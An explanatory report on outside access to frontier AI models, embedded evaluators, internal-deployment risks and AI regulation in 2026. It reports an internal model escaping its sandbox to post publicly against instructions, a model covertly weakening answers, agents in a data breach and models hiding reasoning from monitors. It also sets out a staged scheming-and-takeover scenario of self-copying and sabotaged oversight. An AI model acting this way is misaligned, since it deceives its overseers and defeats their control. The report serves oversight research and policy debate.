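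The effect on competition would also depend on the kind of rule. Paperwork and audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. A capability limit that applies to every company is harder on the leaders at first, because companies below the limit can keep improving their models while those at the limit have to stop. But nobody could overtake the leaders until regulators raised the limit, and by that time the leaders might have a stronger hold on their customers.

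## Can outside researchers study a model they cannot freely use?

Outside researchers can study how a restricted model answers their questions, but most can't test it without its filters, look inside it or find out how its developer trained it. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had given a few organisations much deeper access. Those organisations can answer some safety questions that no other outsiders can, but other researchers can't repeat their work.

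### What open research needs

Researchers need a version of the model that stays the same. Suppose a team finds that a model gets 12% of drug doses wrong, and three months later another team finds an error rate of 6%. The difference comes from their methods or from chance if both teams used the same version, but the model may have improved if the developer updated it in between. Other teams also need the original prompts, settings and tools to reproduce the result.

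Freedom to publish matters because readers need to know that an unfavourable result would have appeared too. Suppose 90% of reviews of a safe model are favourable, compared with 30% of reviews of an unsafe one. If the reviewer would have published either way, a favourable review is three times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. Now suppose the developer can quietly block bad reviews, and commissions up to three until it gets a good one. The chance that the public sees a favourable review becomes

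safe model: 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%

unsafe model: 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%

A favourable review is now only about 1.5 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, so readers learn much less from it, even if everything in it is true.

Researchers also need the weights or the training records to answer some questions. With the weights, they can look for signals inside the model and change those signals. The training records show which behaviour received high scores during training.

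| Access | A question researchers can answer | A question they can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How often does the product refuse harmless medical questions? | Does a refusal come from the model or from a filter around it? |
| Fixed version through a programming interface | Does another team get the same error rate on the same tasks? | What could the model do with its safeguards off? |
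| Vetted access with some safeguards off | Can the model build a working attack when no filter blocks it? | Which signals inside the model lead it to attack? |
| Downloadable weights | Does suppressing a signal of test awareness change the model's behaviour? | Did training reward that behaviour? |
| Weights, training records and staff, inside the company | Did the behaviour become more common during training? | Would a team with no ties to the company reach the same conclusion? |

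An evaluator inside a company can learn more about a model's history than someone who downloads the weights. But thousands of people can check a finding about a downloadable model, while readers of a finding from inside the company have to trust a few evaluators.

### Mathematics from an unreleased model

Outsiders can verify some results without access to the model. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model that nobody outside the company could use. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

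A formal proof consists of a precise statement and a series of steps, which a small program checks against the rules of logic. For example, one can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing the numbers as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers. Their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is even. The program rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the steps, so anyone with the file can repeat it, even if the model no longer exists.

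A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. If someone defined a term so that nothing fits it, a proof about everything the term covers would pass the check but be worthless. The proof also mustn't assume what it is supposed to prove. Mathematicians can check both points from the file alone.

Outside researchers can't tell from a finished proof how many attempts failed, how much computing power the attempts used or whether a person supplied the main idea. The number of failures matters a great deal for judging the model's ability. If the model solved 722 problems, its success rate was 72% if it attempted 1,000 but only 0.7% if it attempted 100,000, and the manuscripts could be the same in both cases. Outsiders would need complete records of the attempts, or a chance to run a fixed version of the model on new problems they chose themselves.

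### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic's public release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how a developer can undermine research on a model that anyone may use. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card described how Fable 5 deliberately weakened its answers, without telling the user, when it detected a request related to advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model. By contrast, Anthropic openly redirected restricted cybersecurity and biology requests to a less powerful model.

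Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but they could affect a large share of the work they targeted. If 0.1% of requests were for AI development, for example, the limits would affect 30% of those requests.

Hidden limits can also distort an experiment's results. Suppose Fable 5 could solve 80% of a set of programming tasks, but hidden limits halved its success rate on a quarter of them. A researcher would measure 70% and conclude that the model was weaker than it is. If the limits were visible, the researcher could exclude the affected tasks and report how many there were.

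Open-source researchers and AI safety experts objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the non-profit research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, and that this would increase the imbalance of power. Anthropic apologised and ended the secrecy within about a day.

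*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for using hidden safeguards. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them for weaknesses. It said hidden ones could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly and block few legitimate requests by mistake. Under the new policy, flagged requests visibly went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and API customers received a reason for each refusal.

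This fixed the problem of misleading results, but researchers still couldn't use Fable 5 for the blocked work. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals entirely. Anthropic argues that they avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms of use. But Anthropic's own research gets the help it denies to others, so the policy also has an obvious commercial benefit.

### The case for open weights

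Researchers who have a model's weights don't need the developer's permission to study it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's June 2025 tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement". METR tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with those companies. A developer also can't change a downloaded model halfway through a study or cut off a researcher's access to it over embarrassing findings.

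Open weights can also make research cheaper. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, an experiment that uses 2 billion tokens would cost $20,000 through a hosted service. A university that already owns suitable computers would pay mainly for electricity and staff. Small models don't need a data centre, and Willison has run a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a laptop. The largest models still need expensive hardware, but several institutions can share it.

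Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) credits open publication with much of the progress in AI, and notes that open software has long improved security because more people can look for weaknesses. Open weights also spread power. If only a few companies hold the strongest models, they decide which research is acceptable, as Anthropic briefly did in secret with Fable 5. Hospitals, universities and governments with their own copies can continue their work when a company changes its policy or closes.

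Supporters of open weights also object to counting every dangerous answer a model gives as an added risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what search engines, closed models and other tools already allow. If textbooks already explain something dangerous, an open model that explains it too adds little risk. Existing defences matter too, because a model that writes convincing spam does little harm if filters stop the spam. The paper found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for cyberattacks or bioweapons.

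### The reply to open weights

The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them, and users can train away the safeguards. If a developer discovers misuse of a hosted model, it can add a filter or require identity checks before customers train the model further. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the developer of an open model with the same dangerous ability would have to make it both refuse misuse and resist retraining. Anthropic acknowledged that it was "not an impartial actor", because it mainly sells closed models. It thought the vast majority of models at the time, and perhaps all, were safe to publish.

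Marginal risk can also mislead people if they judge each release separately. Suppose every new open model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 0.2 percentage points over the models already available. Each release looks almost harmless, but after ten releases the chance has risen by 2 percentage points. Comparing every new model with a fixed starting point would show the total increase.

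The case for open weights is strong for models well below the frontier, where similar tools already exist and research benefits from free access. But it is weak for a new model that can break into hardened systems, because the added risk may be large and the release cannot be undone. If comparable open models arrive within months, waiting delays some research but doesn't prevent it. Until then, independent researchers have to study older models, which may behave differently. Newer models are better at recognising tests, for example.

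### Structured access, protected testers and government institutes

With structured access, a developer can give researchers a version of the model that does not change, turn off some safeguards or provide measurements from inside the model. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. Outside testers examined GPT-5's ability to work on its own, plan laboratory work and hack computers, and its tendency to deceive. Researchers learn far more this way than by questioning a model through a public interface, but the developer chooses the testers and can end their access.

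Testers who try to get past a public product's safeguards to report weaknesses may break the terms of use, and the developer can close their accounts or sue them. Legal protection for good-faith testing would prevent this if testers followed agreed rules, such as staying out of other people's data and reporting dangerous flaws privately before publication. It would have to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, since losing access is enough to end a study. Testers might have to register in advance because a developer can't easily tell their requests from an attacker's. This protection would help people study released products, but wouldn't give them access to a model the developer withholds.

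Employees who work with outsiders may need protection too. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face breach. The stated reason was some form of improper information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. He thinks the firings, justified or not, could discourage others from speaking to evaluators.

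Government institutes can test abilities that private researchers can't, because some of the relevant security knowledge is classified. For example, AISI tested Astra before its release with the cyber classifiers off. Public funding also makes an institute less dependent on the developer. But the institute may have to keep some findings secret, and its access can depend on politics, as European agencies found with Mythos Preview.

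For wider use, Anthropic proposed a two-stage system in 2024. Companies would first run quick, automated tests that seldom miss a problem, even if they raise many false alarms. Experts would then examine only the models those tests flagged. This would keep costs down for small companies, and the same tests could apply to open and closed models. But the quick tests would have to be reliable, because experts would never examine a dangerous model that passed them.

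### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's, and can watch a model develop, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Amodei committed Anthropic to an embedded evaluator programme in his September essay, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with access to the company's internal systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Without the architecture, they may be unable to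 explain some behaviour, even if they can measure it well.

OpenAI's programme began in November and gives its assessors less. The table leaves out METR's work there, which has a separate agreement.

| Evaluator | Task | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No approval needed; Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
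| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to defeat safeguards, and whether monitors would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests after training | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
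| Goodfire at OpenAI | Signals inside models during training | Will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR will examine a reinforcement learning run at OpenAI, and in that run it can choose its own priorities and sample different versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. According to thezvi, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

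OpenAI also limits assessors' conversations with its staff. According to NPR's report, reposted by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion. No assessor has access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

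Apollo Research can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps Apollo from publishing rumours as findings, but it also gives OpenAI influence over evidence that exists only in conversation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers know that something is missing even if they don't know what. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

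Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the research teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but the published terms support much of its criticism. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes reasonably close to what Amodei promised. OpenAI's short, narrow projects may produce useful research, but they don't give researchers the employee-level access that Altman pledged.

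By early December, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. These reviews assess the company's own account of its risks. Apollo's work at OpenAI lasts four months, so it will run until March 2027 if it began when it was announced on 16 November. Transluce has six weeks, and both sides plan a further assessment of eight weeks early in 2027.

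### What METR and Redwood could see at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had already done two reviews at OpenAI during the summer. The terms of those reviews show how much the details of access matter.

| | Hugging Face investigation | Test of internal monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August | 21 July to 11 August |
| Reviewers | Two from METR and one from Redwood | One from each organisation |
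| Access | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning, the agents' messages and nine OpenAI researchers | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff |
| Important gaps | The main model, and how training had produced its behaviour | Whether OpenAI's later repairs worked |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the reviewers could state whether any of it was important | Only a broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions |

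OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how agents carried out the attack, but not how many other agents stayed out of it. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, OpenAI added a set of 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the final collection covered slightly more than 90% of agent activity on that board.

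The reviewers could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could read what the model had done, but could not change its instructions and see whether it would attack again. OpenAI had a good security reason for this decision, but it prevented the best test of any explanation for the model's behaviour.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read in six days, so the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had made up about 5% of the agents involved. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. METR still considers the investigation valuable.

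The public saw less evidence than OpenAI did. The private report contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, and the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. Publication was even more limited after the monitoring test. Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI received a full 61-page report on the weaknesses. Publishing every detail would have helped people or agents exploit them, but readers of the summary can't judge how serious the weaknesses were or tell what OpenAI removed.

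### Who pays for outside reviews

Accenture plans to match Anthropic's investment of at least $1 billion in evaluation, but *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, while non-profit evaluators would use their own money. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard because it has had a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025.

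METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR reports that donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to refuse fees. A university researcher without such support would find it much harder to do the same work. An evaluator can also depend on a company without taking its money. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

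That dependence has not stopped METR from publishing criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any of its outside evaluators.

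## What are the risks of a model that never leaves the company?

A model that never leaves the company can still write code, run experiments and help build its successor, often with wider permissions and fewer safeguards than a public product. It can damage the company's systems or act outside them without permission, and a hidden fault could spread to later models. The people who control it may also gain power that nobody outside the company can see. Apart from the breaches during training and testing, the publicly known harm from unreleased models consists mostly of small accidents, and the worst dangers are still hypothetical.

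### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In September the company published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, and estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

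The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where no human does. At AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at AL5 would find a problem, then develop, test and introduce a solution without human help. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but that Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. The 26% figure therefore doesn't mean that Claude built a quarter of its successor alone.

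Anthropic produced the figure itself from internal records such as Slack messages. An agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks from a weekly sample of 20% of the work, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, an Italian news report. Claude was therefore helping to classify its own work and may have misjudged how much it contributed. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and that there is no standard method. The index also doesn't measure how much time Claude saves. Research might speed up very little if people spend most of the saved hours checking Claude's work.

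METR's November estimate, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. It had scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, partly because it might show competitors how to go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

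### Wider permissions and less outside scrutiny

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare internal and external deployment on six points.

| | Model open to customers | Model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Refusal training, filters and usage limits | Fewer limits, and sometimes a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request |
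| Access | Logged use through a fixed interface | Staff may change the model's standing instructions or connect it to other tools and AI systems |
| Work | Customers' tasks, with little access to the company's own data | AI research, business strategy and analysis of detailed user data |
| Visibility | Users, researchers, journalists and rivals can notice problems | Outsiders depend on what the company discloses |
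| Boundaries | Separate versions that customers expect to stay stable | A changing network of models, code and training runs |
| Accountability | Public criticism can push the company to fix problems | Little outside pressure |

Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of release because a company's use of its strongest models today affects which products it can sell later and how soon. An internal model can therefore affect people who never use it.

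The table describes common or possible arrangements, and companies differ. By November 2026, for example, OpenAI applied the same cyber and biology classifiers to internal use as to its public products.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), explains why a company might give an internal model wide permissions. To do AI research well, the model may need to read the company's code, write new code and launch experiments. A model that can read the training code could leak it, and if it can also change the code, it could alter the next model. Companies also have weaker commercial reasons to make an internal model safe, since no customer will see it fail. The report found little public evidence about actual practice, but it notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

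Anthropic has since reported that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions, so that rate implies over 21,000 blocks in a month. Some may have been false alarms, and the count leaves out anything the monitor missed.

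A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 went to human reviewers. Business Today reports that the system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people saw roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts. At that scale, oversight depends almost entirely on the automatic tools.

### A public post against instructions

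On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internally deployed model had posted its work publicly. This was the long-running model whose use OpenAI paused and later resumed. It was taking part in an internal evaluation based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which asked for public entries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After about an hour it found a way past the sandbox's limits.

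OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did little harm because the method was just an improvement in training. If the model had published a dangerous discovery or a customer's data, closing the entry would have been just as ineffective.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private answers to a problem it was supposed to solve itself, and kept trying after an automatic check blocked its first attempt. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions was not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. So it built a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can stop the session, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.

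As of 20 July, several weeks after it began restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards. One of the low-severity actions that the safeguards missed in its replays was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on one machine, but it timed out. The low rating seems reasonable for a single machine, but the same mistake could be serious if the model had permission to stop programs across a data centre.

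### How a company could lose control of its model

Stix and colleagues describe two severe scenarios. In the first, a company uses an AI system to automate its research without knowing that the system is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Their example develops in stages:

1. The company gives the system a broad mission to improve AI research. Early results are excellent, such as a cut of two-thirds in training costs.
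2. Impressed, the developers give it harder work, more computing power and more freedom.
3. The system meets obstacles, including ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its goal. Quietly getting round them helps it succeed, and that success reinforces the behaviour.
4. Gaining resources and avoiding oversight become lasting goals, and the system hides them from its developers.
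5. It makes concealed copies of itself, weakens monitoring, sabotages safety research or influences how the company trains its successors.
6. When staff discover what has happened, copies may be running throughout the company and its partners, and regaining control may be extremely hard or impossible.

There is some evidence for the third stage. OpenAI's long-running model worked around restrictions to finish its tasks, and the company found that training had rewarded some attempts to probe a sandbox's limits. The fourth stage is much less certain. A model that breaks a rule to finish one task doesn't necessarily have a goal that persists across tasks, and the public record of 2026 includes no case of a model secretly building up power over many months. But a model that schemed successfully would be hard to detect, so the lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring.

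Faster research makes this scenario more dangerous because staff have less time to examine each model. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a model needs to reach a given level of performance. They assume that efficiency normally triples each year, and that AI assistance raises the yearly gain to a factor of nine. The time t, in years, needed for a normal year's progress is then

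9ᵗ = 3, so t = 0.5

They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but if efficiency grows ninefold in a year instead of threefold, research is going twice as fast, and a year's progress takes six months. If research went three times as fast, efficiency would grow 27-fold in a year. Their result happens to match METR's central estimate for Anthropic, although METR measured general abilities rather than efficiency. The table applies the same reasoning to METR's range.

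| Speed compared with before | Time needed for a year's progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | About 9 months |
| 2 times | 6 months |
| 3 times | 4 months |

If AI development doubles in speed, the technology advances as far during a three-month safety review as it used to in six months. A company can keep the review at three months and accept that its results will be out of date sooner, or shorten it and learn less.

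Research can speed up this much while people still do essential parts of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR's November estimate suggests that this criticism was justified. METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

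### How a few people could gain power

The second scenario could happen even if the models obey the company. A company uses its internal models to make rapid progress, mainly through better software. Because this takes little new hardware, there are no large building projects that might alert outsiders. The company soon has the equivalent of an enormous workforce and can outcompete human firms in almost any business before regulators can respond.

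In Stix and colleagues' example, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model and begin using it for their own purposes, perhaps as the project's aims gradually change. A traditional coup needs many people, any of whom might refuse to take part or reveal the plan. This group could rely on AI instead, using it to manipulate the public, break into automated military systems or develop weapons in secret. Power could also shift without a plot if a government came to depend on one company's AI for critical work.

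Better alignment alone would not solve this problem, because a perfectly obedient model would carry out the group's orders. The scenario assumes that the company gets far ahead and that hardware doesn't hold it back. Leading American developers are usually only months apart, so a rival might catch up before one company became so dominant. But automated research could widen the gap, and outsiders might not notice. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had kept its old pace, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear when METR included unreleased models.

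### The debate over internal-only models

On 24 November 2026 Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released. The debates were about whether to deploy future frontier models only internally and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the control problems could be solved, while others wanted training to stop.

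According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading account of it. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said its responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of its models.

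The report draws on many sources, so it is good evidence that the debate exists. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are, because it includes no test scores, incident rates or independent measurements. It also doesn't include the share of employees who hold these views, and worried employees may be more willing to speak to a reporter.

Under one proposal, companies would keep their strongest models in-house and offer customers narrower products for business, science or mathematics. This would prevent much of the misuse that comes with wide access. But the models could still take unauthorised actions or speed up the development of stronger ones, and thieves could steal their weights. Business Today reports researchers' warning that internal testing and use also carry risks, and OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models'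 abilities. Anthropic's pause of 30 November applies to general release, so it doesn't by itself limit what the company's own staff and agents do with a model.

### Controls on internal use

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test a model for dangerous abilities and scheming before staff use it for real work, and decide beforehand which results would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before internal use. In some other industries, a government agency has to approve early use. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, must issue an experimental certificate before a manufacturer can flight-test a new aircraft, and the certificate limits where the aircraft may fly.

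A single review is less suitable for a model that changes every week. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can keep training an internal model and connecting it to other systems without announcing a new version. A company would therefore have to repeat the review after specified changes, such as training the model further or giving it permission to alter production code.

Limits on access can reduce the damage when a review misses something. Under Stix and colleagues' plan, security research teams might get full access while product and sales staff get little or none. A company could also cap the share of critical code that a model may write on its own, and require a person to approve that code. An oversight board, preferably with outside members or government involvement, would make the final decision on internal deployment. The board would also make it harder for a few executives to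 use a model secretly.

Stix and colleagues want companies to give selected government agencies a system card before internal deployment, along with test results and the rules for who may use the model. When a model could threaten national security, the agency would also get a safety case and help to prepare an emergency plan. The public would get only general information, because details could encourage competitors to race. Outsiders would therefore depend heavily on the agency, which depends on the company because it can't easily ask about a system it doesn't know exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

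Employees may be the first to know that a company has hidden a model or ignored its own rules. Stix and colleagues propose an anonymous reporting channel run by an independent organisation, with penalties for demoting, harassing or otherwise retaliating against those who report. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggests making it illegal for a developer to lie about following its published safety framework. Existing whistleblower protections would then cover employees who reported such a lie, because it would be a violation of the law.

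### Early access for safety researchers

Strict limits on internal use could slow safety research. Researchers need access to a model to study how it deceives its monitors or to test a new safeguard on it. OpenAI learned about its long-running model's worst behavior by letting staff use it. If safety teams had to wait for every review to finish, they might discover a fault only after the company had started training the next model.

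A company can limit access to a new model so that safety teams can use it early while other staff and agents wait. Researchers can study the model in a sandbox before internal deployment, and a small group can then use it for real work under close monitoring. They don't need to give it permission to change production code or train its successor.

Anthropic's figures suggest that such an exception would cover only a small part of internal use. During one week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for the company's AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power for the part of that research driven by AI. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power. Even so, a rule that delayed everything except safety work would hold back most of the computing.

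Researchers also need to distinguish studying a model from relying on it to do safety research. Stix and colleagues warn that a scheming model could sabotage work intended to expose it. A team that uses a new model to design its own monitor should have people, or another model the team has good reason to trust, check the result.

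## What do governments require before release?

As of early December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a law requiring developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Their laws mostly require developers to document risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and many of these duties begin only when a model reaches customers. The US government went well beyond these duties in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit another model to customers the government had cleared.

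### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mainly covers models already on the market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts models that exist solely for scientific research. Most work in a development sandbox is therefore outside the Act. That probably includes OpenAI's work on the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, since the company never planned to release it.

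Under the EU AI Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for use in the EU as part of its business, even for free. A limited preview can count if EU customers take part, so a developer that keeps its preview outside the EU may postpone its duties under the Act. Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It's unclear whether this exclusion covers a model that writes most of the code in its developer's products.

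The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, secure the models and their hardware, and report serious incidents to regulators.

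The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold. A company that plans its training runs in advance may know this, and so have to notify the Commission, before training ends.

These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, but it can now demand information, conduct its own evaluation and make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

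### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers more of a company's private work. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A computer cluster performing 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second would pass the European threshold in about three days and the Californian one in about a month.

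The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and manage the dangers of internal use, including the danger that a model evades their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months. They must publish a report on each new model by the time it is released.

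SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't set a required level of safety. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Most of the incidents it defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe, though one category covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach, in which agents took a limited amount of data and injured nobody, fits these definitions poorly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September also reports that state laws don't cover the breach.

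New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped that ban and brought the act close to California's. New York, though, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315.

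Congress may limit state regulation of AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Those are the main subjects of the Californian and New York laws. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed allowing stronger state laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

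### The June executive order

President Trump began his second term by cancelling a Biden-era requirement that AI companies send the government their safety test results. After Claude Mythos Preview showed how well a model could find software flaws, his administration debated for months whether to review models before release. An early draft of the resulting order would have made the review mandatory, and a later draft would have given the government 90 days for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

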